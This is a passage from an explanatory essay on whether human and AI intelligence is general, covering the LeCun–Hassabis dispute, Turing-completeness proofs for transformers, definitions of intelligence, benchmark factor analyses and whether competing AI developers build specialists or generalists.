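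The formula assumes that nobody catches the errors. Doing every step three times and going with the majority triples the work, but if the slips are independent, it raises the chance of getting through a thousand steps correctly to 99.7 percent. The formula is therefore a poor argument against any system that can check what it has written, whether a person or a language model.

LeCun and Hassabis agree on nearly all of this, but differ over how much it matters that "enough time" may be longer than anyone has. Goldfeder and colleagues add that planning, a large part of what people mean by being able to do anything, is intractable in the worst case. With 50 yes-or-no facts about the world, a planner faces about 10^15 possible situations. A system built for one kind of problem can often ignore most of them, but a general system can't determine in advance which ones to ignore.

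### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain.

Deutsch's argument relies on the idea of a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He holds that the human brain is such a machine and that understanding is a computation, so a human could understand any explanation that another mind could. A human might be too slow or have too little memory, but technology can make up for both. Deutsch concludes that other minds could be faster or have more memory than ours but could not differ in kind.

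LeCun is probably right that a child with the scrambled optic nerve he described in his earlier interview would never see well. But researchers could record the signals on the scrambled fibers and reconstruct the picture. Fibers that carry neighboring points of the world tend to be active together, so the researchers could use these patterns to work out which fibers belong side by side, and then print the picture. People could therefore do the task even though the visual system couldn't. Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues list echolocation as something animals do much better than people, but people have built sonar to locate objects by sound.

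These cases support Deutsch's claim but don't prove it. If humans can run any program, they could follow an explanation supplied as a series of steps, but human curiosity, starting from what people know now, might never arrive at that explanation. Deutsch also needs the premise that human creativity can find any explanation, and the theory of computation doesn't provide it.

Following the steps may not amount to understanding, either. A clerk can follow a program for translating Chinese without learning any Chinese. If a proof had ten billion steps and no shorter version, a team could check it over many lifetimes without anyone understanding why the theorem is true.

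### Are language models Turing-complete?

Hassabis's claim covers AI foundation models as well as brains. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which each new token depends on a weighted mixture of earlier ones. Since 2019, researchers have tried to prove that transformers are Turing-complete, and whether they are depends on assumptions about precision, memory and input length.

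According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), the first proof needed numbers of unlimited precision, labels for each token's position, and "hard-max" attention, which gives all the weight to the earlier token with the highest relevance score. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every earlier token some weight. If one token scores 2 and another scores 1, softmax gives the first 73 percent of the weight, but if a thousand other tokens score 1, the first gets only 0.27 percent. A real transformer can therefore fail to pick out the one symbol that matters in a long calculation.

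One solution is to give the model an external memory, the equivalent of paper. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to a memory that it could read and write. With a fixed set of prompts and no change to its weights, the model exactly imitated the universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Without the memory, a deterministic model that reads a limited amount of text has only finitely many states, like the device that compares *a*'s and *b*'s.

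*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the ordinary software around Schuurmans's model did part of the computing. It shows that a language model can imitate a universal machine without such help, but only with a more general way of generating text, which lets the model work through a string of any length while seeing only a limited part at once.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof of Turing-completeness for softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The transformer in the proof simulates a machine that stores everything in a few counters, rather than one that locates symbols on a tape, because softmax is well suited to comparing how often different tokens have appeared. However, the simulation can take exponentially longer than the original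 computation, and the precision it requires grows with the length of that computation.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid both drawbacks by building a larger transformer for a higher time limit. Its depth and width are proportional to the logarithm of the limit, so raising the limit from a million steps to a trillion only doubles them. They calculate that the 16-bit numbers common in practice are precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. But each transformer works only up to its own time limit.

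*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that one fixed transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on arbitrarily long inputs. The answer to 1 + 1 + … + 1 changes with every additional 1, but a transformer that rounds its numbers eventually can't distinguish one very long sum from another, because its codes for positions start to repeat and the weights on individual tokens become so small that they round to zero.

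Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. In a transformer with *L* layers, changing one earlier symbol in an input of length *n* changes the final output by at most a constant times

(ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*.

For a three-layer transformer, this limit falls by a factor of 250 as the input grows from a thousand symbols to a million. But changing a single digit can change the answer to a sum. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no fixed transformer can solve arithmetic problems of every length while keeping the right token ahead of the alternatives by a fixed margin.

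They also prove that agents are Turing-complete. They define an agent as a system of finite-precision transformers that choose and carry out each step, with a memory that can grow and simple tools. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) proves a similar theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For any Turing machine, there are weights that make a transformer running in a loop reproduce the machine's tape after any number of steps. On each pass, attention looks up the relevant symbols and another part of the network applies the machine's rule.

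| System | Turing-complete? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic language model that reads a limited amount of text | No | It has finitely many states |
| One fixed transformer with finite precision and a chain of thought | No | It confuses very long inputs |
| Softmax transformer whose precision can grow | Yes | It can imitate a machine with counters |
| Family of low-precision transformers of increasing size | Only as a family | Each one has a time limit |
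| Transformer with a growing external memory | Yes | It works like a person with paper |

So Hassabis's comparison between brains and AI models is fairly accurate. Each has a finite core that can compute anything, given enough time and somewhere to write.

### Running a program and finding it

However, even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbor are both 0, or if it and both its neighbors are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that this system can carry out any computation, given the right starting pattern. Yet it learns nothing, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

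Turing-completeness is therefore too weak a test of generality, since it would make a simple cellular automaton as general as a physicist. LeCun's count of possible tasks has the opposite problem of making every finite device look specialized.

Hassabis could reply that he meant learning anything computable, not just computing it. But a learning method is itself a program, so a person with enough paper could follow any such method, including one much better than the brain's own. Someone would still have to supply that method, just as someone has to set up the pattern for Rule 110. What a system can learn by itself depends on the learning method it already has.

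No learning method can do everything that Hassabis's wording suggests. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no computable learner can eventually identify every computable function from examples, even with unlimited time and data. A learner that tries every possible program until one fits the examples may run into programs that never finish, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow.

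The problem disappears if the learner knows a limit on how long the right program takes to run. It can then abandon any program that exceeds the limit, and it will eventually find one that fits. But there are about 10^30 programs that are 100 bits long, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Learning is also hard by a more practical standard. A class of functions is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough to make a large error unlikely, whichever function in the class is correct. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that the class of all computable functions fails this test when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

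The reason is how flexible the class is. Suppose a learner knows that the right rule is "yes above some number, no below it". If 3 is a yes, 5 must be one too, so each example rules out many possibilities. If the rule could be any program, knowing that 3 is a yes implies nothing about 5, just as nothing followed about the unseen mushroom, because a program can contain a list of arbitrary answers. Being able to represent every rule makes learning harder unless the learner prefers some rules to others.

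Research on transformers shows the same gap between what weights could do and what training finds. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a transformer trained on short chains of thought can continue correctly on longer ones. In the paper's idealized model of training, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, correct continuation can be guaranteed only for problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems however long the input is. The class includes deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, but computer scientists believe it excludes evaluating long nested formulas in logic.

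Kraus and colleagues remove the barrier with a different format, which gives every cell of the imitated tape its own label and records only changes. Suppose a cell starts at 0, then changes twice from 0 to 1 and once from 1 to 0. The transformer can tell that the cell now holds 1 by comparing these counts, without finding the latest entry. With this format and a vocabulary that grows with the problem, transformers can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. Kraus and colleagues also found that the format helped small trained transformers and three existing language models.

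Brösamle and Eckstein caution that their theorems describe what transformers can express and don't guarantee that training will find it. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic trial and error. Models that regularly summarized their progress and discarded the rest reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the full record failed once it grew too long. A larger model handled longer records, but higher numerical precision hardly helped.

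The theorems about transformers don't apply to brains, so none of this shows how well people learn. But it does mean that even if a brain can compute anything, we need evidence about human learning to conclude that it can learn anything, and the theory of computation can't provide that evidence.

### Four definitions of the goal

The term "universal intelligence", which Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence, comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg later founded DeepMind with Hassabis and others. In 2007, Legg and Hutter defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as

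Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π).

Here μ is an environment, and the sum covers all computable environments that give a limited total reward. V_μ(π) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that gets 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the others scores 0.113, while an agent that gets 0.5 in all three scores 0.079. The specialist scores higher because the simplest environment has most of the total weight. So even a measure called universal doesn't necessarily give broader agents higher scores. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and no program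 can calculate K in general.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and how different the new tasks are. By this definition, someone who learns Italian in a month after years of Spanish may be no more intelligent than someone who takes a year but knows no related language. Chollet called human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

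LeCun has since made a similar point. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. He argues that current language models aren't intelligent by that standard, because accumulated knowledge and learned skills don't count.

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be feasible, consistent and measurable. They object to most existing definitions and propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't.

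| Definition | What it measures | Tasks it covers | Objection in the SAI paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Reward earned | All computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | Not feasible for a finite system |
| Chollet's definition | Efficiency in acquiring skills | A chosen range | Inconsistent, because human intelligence isn't really general |
| AGI, as Hassabis described it | Performance | Nearly any cognitive task humans can do | Inconsistent, because it leaves out physical tasks and anything humans can't do |
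| SAI | Speed of learning new tasks | Anything humans can do, plus other useful tasks | |

The paper replies to Hassabis that it isn't confusing the two kinds of intelligence, because humans have neither. They can't act intelligently in all computable environments or adapt to every computable task. The paper says it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, which seems to concede less than LeCun's reply on X, though the difference may only be that LeCun was imagining a person with pen and paper. Either way, the paper considers Turing-completeness irrelevant, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

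### Problems with SAI

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" but keep most of what people mean by it. SAI covers more than Hassabis's description of AGI, since it includes physical tasks and tasks beyond human ability. Most people would consider a machine general if it could learn to beat people at everything they do.

One possible defense is that SAI only has to be able to learn each task, not perform them all at once. This avoids dividing finite resources among countless tasks, because the system can devote itself to one task and then move on. But Hassabis describes a general learner the same way. This defense is also hard to reconcile with the paper's slogan that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, unless the slogan refers to the specialists that the adaptable system turns into.

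Legg and Hutter offer universal intelligence as a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nobody reaches the top, so the complaint that it isn't feasible is also too hasty. The paper also raises a better objection, that nobody can turn the formula directly into a practical test.

Speed of learning also has problems as a measure. Suppose one system learns to identify plant diseases in ten minutes after training on millions of photographs of plants, and another takes ten hours but had no earlier training on plants. Measured by speed alone, the first is more intelligent. Chollet's definition avoids this problem by taking prior knowledge and experience into account. A system that already knows a task also needs no time to learn it, so measuring speed could reward the accumulated skill that LeCun says isn't intelligence.

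Speed also has to be averaged over some set of tasks. Suppose system A learns nine tasks in an hour each but can never learn the tenth, while system B learns all ten in five hours each. Which is better depends on how much the tenth task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues count only useful tasks, but leave others to define usefulness. They also require a goal to be measurable, and SAI doesn't fully meet that requirement until someone supplies the definition.

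Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues read this as a claim that language alone is enough for intelligence, and reply with Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The test requires both a body that can handle a kettle and the ability to cope with an unfamiliar place. Having such a body isn't obviously part of intelligence, since a paralyzed person would fail the test too. Coping with an unfamiliar place is much closer to what SAI is supposed to measure, and a language model that could guide a stranger around the kitchen by phone would show that ability without a body.

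### How much of the dispute is about words?

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is over the word "general", as LeCun himself said. They agree that any finite system must suit some problems better than others, that a person with unlimited paper and time could compute anything, and that people play chess worse than computers. Hassabis calls a system general if it can take on a very wide range of tasks, whereas LeCun reserves the word for a system that suits all problems equally well. No finite system could be general by LeCun's standard, so we learn little about humans in particular from his claim that they aren't.

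The two men's positions in this dispute also don't predict their views on language models. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both had told audiences at Davos that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it. One can believe that brains are general and still doubt that a particular kind of AI will match them.

But some factual questions remain whichever definition we choose. One is how quickly human learning gets worse as tasks become less like those evolution prepared people for. LeCun expects a steep decline, and Hassabis points to science and aircraft as signs of a gentle one, but neither has offered measurements. Another question is whether tools and explicit reasoning can always make up for what the brain does badly, as they would with the scrambled optic nerve. If some useful and explainable facts remained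 out of reach even with the best tools, Deutsch would be wrong, and LeCun's blind spots would limit what people can learn, not just how fast they learn it.

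## Have competing AI developers built specialists or generalists?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies now compete for many of the same customers, and the models they promote most are meant to do almost everything. Goldfeder and colleagues, however, expect the AI market to favor specialists. They argue that customers will choose systems that suit the areas that matter over models that are too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate in those areas.

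Models that all claim to be generalists could still have different strengths, so we need to compare what they can do.

### One dimension in the benchmark scores

Benchmarks are standard tests for AI models. If developers had built specialists, a model that did well on math benchmarks would often do badly on others, such as tests of how well it can operate a computer.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organization Epoch AI looked for such patterns using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. It then finds another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

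If *K* benchmarks all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component captures this share of the variance:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

With twelve unrelated benchmarks, the share is only 8 percent. With twelve benchmarks that have a correlation of 0.79, it is 81 percent.

Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, and all the benchmarks counted positively toward it. A model that did well on one benchmark therefore usually did well on the others.

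The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. Models with high values on it were good at office tasks and at operating computers, but relatively bad at understanding video and at the hardest math. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

This analysis could not have found extreme specialists. A system that predicts protein structures can't take eight tests of coding and general knowledge, so it would not be in the data. The result shows that general-purpose models have similar profiles, but it doesn't rule out specialists elsewhere in the market.

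Other studies also find a dominant general dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Researchers disagree about how many smaller dimensions there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

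### How progress can hide specialization

A general dimension can appear even if every developer has a specialty. Suppose two developers each release an old model and a new one:

| Model | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, old | 30 | 20 |
| Developer B, old | 20 | 30 |
| Developer A, new | 80 | 70 |
| Developer B, new | 70 | 80 |

At any given time, A is better at math and B is better at coding. But the math and coding scores have a correlation of 0.92, and the first principal component explains 96 percent of the variance, because both new models are much better than both old ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that, for this reason, correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates.

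Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of progress. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and included 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component captured 79 percent of the variance.

Zhu then used factor analysis, a related method that uses only the variance the benchmarks share. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5 percent of that variance. After Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts, the figure fell to 59.6 percent. In the example with two developers, the same correction would leave a correlation of −1.

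So models released at about the same time still seem to differ mainly in general ability. However, the size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from an increase of 5 percentage points to a decrease of 33. Zhu also checked whether the remaining general factor reflects differences in size, since leaderboards list small, cheap models alongside large ones. Taking training compute into account did not weaken the factor any further, but compute was known for only 58 models.

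The smaller dimensions still contain some information. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of paid or practical work from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. But the three factors lost this advantage when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

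*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports signs that models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later figure comes from just four models, so one more could change it a lot, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows no such drop, though it also mixes models of different ages.

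### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Benchmark totals can't show whether two models give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

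The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when advertising phone cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, even if their ideas have nothing in common. They compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request and found a typical similarity of about 0.71. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

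This criticism explains only part of the effect, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80 percent of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models compared time to a river. Time was one of the topics with the least varied metaphors among the 12 they tested. Neither team collected answers from people, who may compare time to a river just as often. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so the models can write different answers but tend to give similar ones.

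Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had three wrong options and models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

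Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a similar result for AI agents that had to follow company policies. When models from two developers failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 30 percent. But a confusing policy or a tempting wrong option could lead even unrelated models to the same mistake. An error in the answer key could also mark two correct models wrong in the same way.

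The models' common profile stands out more when people take the same tests. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that a single scale couldn't fit both patterns, and replaced it with four. The exact scales are tentative, since only 6 percent of the possible scores were available and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the contrast suggests that a single dimension describes AI models well partly because they are so similar.

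### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading developers have very similar scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

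Models with similar scores can still perform very differently at work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. Fable 5.2 met an average of 82 percent of the requirements for an employee's work and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent, although the two are nearly tied on the index. No model met all the requirements on any task.

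This 17-point gap is new. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 percent in the October round. That round had only 11 tasks, so a complete reversal on one task would have moved a model's average by 9 points. The gap appeared within a month, on one organization's tasks, so it may not last.

The gap doesn't show that the models specialize, either, because Fable 5.2 could be better at all of Epoch AI's work. To show different specialties, each model would have to beat the other at something. Lee reports this pattern in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of math benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

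*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, supports the same conclusion. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were already relatively strong at computer work and weak at advanced math, so this difference between the two developers seems to have lasted.

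The difference is small, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the general index and GPT-5, released a little over a year later, scores 150. If the software engineering index uses the same scale, Fable 5.1's 3-point lead equals about two months of progress.

Models from one developer can also differ as much as models from rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measured how often AI agents completed freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 15.8 percent of projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. The gap between Anthropic's two models was larger than the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

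### General models against specialized ones

Programming contests offer an unusually direct comparison of specialists and generalists. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI adapted o1, a general reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI trained the specialized version, o1-ioi, further on programming and added hand-designed strategies for choosing which solutions to submit. It later tested o3, a newer general model, without those strategies.

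| System | Type | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | Olympiad points with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General | 1,673 | |
| o1-ioi | Specialized | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | General | 2,724 | 396 |

The specialist, o1-ioi, beat the general model it came from by 541 rating points, and the next general model, o3, beat o1-ioi by 510. o3's 396 points would also have earned a gold medal, which o1-ioi could reach only with 10,000 submissions per problem. So specialization worked, but the advantage lasted only one generation of models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o3 also had more training, including on programming.

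A general model also overtook a specialist on medical exam questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, given carefully designed prompts, scored 90.2 percent on questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra training in medicine, had scored 86.5 percent. Better prompts might have helped Med-PaLM 2 too, and exam questions cover only a small part of medicine.

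Specialists still lead where the task is far from ordinary text. At a 2020 contest in predicting protein structures, AlphaFold's typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best entry. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model's forecasts of storms' paths in the first part of the 2026 season were up to 30 percent better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones.

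But these specialists beat other specialists and human forecasters, not general models trained on similar data.

The cases fit a pattern in which general models catch up with specialists on work that consists of text or code, but specialists keep their lead where the data takes another form, such as atmospheric measurements. If that pattern holds, general models could catch up in more fields as developers train them on more kinds of data.

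### What keeps the models alike

Most developers start with similar text from the internet, so their models learn many of the same things before competition for customers begins. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that some developers may be training on text written by other models, intentionally or not.

Developers compete on the same benchmarks, which is one way competition makes their models more alike. When Google released Gemini 3, it published results on 19 benchmarks. A developer that neglects one area will have a visibly low score there, so it has a reason to fix its weaknesses as well as build on its strengths.

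Distillation has the same effect when a company trains its model on a stronger rival's outputs. The new model picks up the rival's strengths and some of its mistakes. If it trains on several rivals' outputs, it picks up a mixture of theirs. Learners in Narang and colleagues' work similarly became broader by using rivals' predictions.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The same article reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. That September, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web) reported that three US security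 agencies had accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

The economics of software also favor generalists. A person who can both treat patients and draft contracts can't do both at once, but a company can run thousands of copies of one model, some answering medical questions and others drafting contracts. Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and serves ten industries, while a specialist for each industry costs $20 million. The ten specialists would together cost twice as much as the general model.

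Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why models improve at everything together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so practice on some helps with the rest (positive transfer). In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's success with coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced math. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also supports the contingent world. But they put that material into general models, so developers need not build specialists even in the contingent world.

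### Where specialists have an advantage

Price is the clearest advantage of a narrow model. In Toloka's tests, Fable 5 was the most reliable model and cost $4.24 per task, while DeepSeek V4 cost $0.40. If a company spent $1 million building a narrow model that did one kind of task as well as Fable 5 and cost as little to run as DeepSeek V4, it would recover its investment after about 260,000 tasks. A bank or an insurer might reach that number quickly, but a small law firm probably wouldn't.

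So far, however, developers have mostly responded to differences in price by offering models of different quality. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. Anthropic's range is similar. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks but thinks it isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

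Kan and colleagues agree that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. The models divide work by difficulty, but each is still a generalist. Jagadeesan and colleagues derived a similar outcome for markets where it is easy to please everyone. All producers in those markets make the same genre and differ only in quality.

Speed can favor smaller, narrower systems too. Epoch AI names Cursor's Tab as one of the prominent specialized models that remain. Tab suggests the next few words of code, so it has to respond while the programmer is typing. But customers can also buy speed from a general model. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 can run 2.5 times as fast for double the usual price.

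Private data has not always been enough for a specialist to beat a generalist, though it should help because rivals can't copy it. The financial company Bloomberg trained a language model, BloombergGPT, on general text and its own large archive of financial documents. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 76 percent of a set of questions about financial reports, compared with 43 percent for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was a much more powerful model overall, so Bloomberg's data may still have been valuable.

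Routing, in which software sends each task to the model that does it best, could change the market more. Suppose model A scores 80 in law and 60 in coding, model B scores 60 in law and 80 in coding, and model C scores 72 in both. A customer who must use one model for everything does best with C, which averages 72 against 70 for the others. A customer who routes tasks gets 80 in both by using A for law and B for coding, and has no use for C. As more customers route their tasks, developers gain less from building a model that is second best at everything.

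Customers may also want a different model from the one their competitors use. In Raghavan's model, this happens when duplicated work loses value.

### Why the market is a poor experiment

We can't compare today's AI models with those from a similar industry in which one company had no rivals. A monopolist might also have built a general model, since one model could serve all its customers.

The developers, unlike Li's learners, didn't start out identical, and they choose their strategies deliberately. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic made its models strong at agentic tasks on purpose. Anthropic might have done so to avoid competing directly with OpenAI, which would be specialization through competition. But it might also have done so because it expected coding to be profitable whatever its rivals did, or because its staff were particularly interested in coding.

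The sample also contains few independent cases. Zhu's 96 configurations represent 89 distinct models, but only a handful of companies build the most capable ones. Each company reuses its data and methods from one model to the next, so a single decision can affect many of the configurations.

Competition could explain why models are alike, through shared benchmarks and distillation, or why they differ, because each developer found a niche. To test whether competition is the cause, a researcher would have to predict in advance which markets would produce specialists, for example those in which more customers route their tasks among models.

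## What would specialization through competition show about intelligence?

If customers begin routing their tasks and AI developers split into specialists, some people will take the split as evidence that intelligence itself is specialized. Li already draws a similar conclusion from the forecasting experiments. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Learners that start out identical become specialists when they compete.
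2. These learners, like all real learners, have limited resources.
3. The tendency to specialize is therefore "a universal property of bounded intelligent systems."

Li's experiments give only weak support to the first premise. Even if that premise is true, the conclusion follows only if the learners' limits cause them to specialize. Those limits can't be the cause in Li's experiments, because every learner has enough memory to master every regime, and doubling that memory would change nothing.

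The argument also relies on two meanings of "limited". Li lists three conditions for specialization: the environment must have several regimes, different methods must work best in them, and resources must be limited. Li uses "limited resources" to mean that learners compete for scarce rewards, but in the conclusion "bounded" describes the learners. A learner with very little memory could have no rivals, so if specialization depends on rivals and a varied environment, it isn't universal among bounded systems.

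Li also presents the result as a way to reconcile LeCun's view with the view that brains are general in the Turing-machine sense: specialization "emerges from general systems under ecological pressure". This account is more plausible, but it undermines the claim about bounded systems. If general systems specialize under pressure, the presence of specialists is evidence of that pressure but little evidence of what each system could have learned.

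Narrow behavior doesn't prove narrow capacity. Suppose a group of workers is equally likely to have wide or narrow capacities. If workers with wide capacities would divide the labor 95 percent of the time, and workers with narrow ones 99 percent of the time, then seeing them divide it raises the probability of narrow capacities only from 50 to 51 percent.

### Retraining for a vacated niche

LeCun's claim is about what one mind can learn, and Hassabis's is about what a brain could learn in principle. Both claims are compatible with a division of labor among many minds.

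Goldfeder and colleagues come closest to discussing this when they separate two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialize in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both reasons circular, because anyone who defines generality by human activities will find that humans have it. But they credit people with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range of tasks that humans evolved to address. They and Hassabis would presumably both expect a lawyer to be able to retrain as a doctor.

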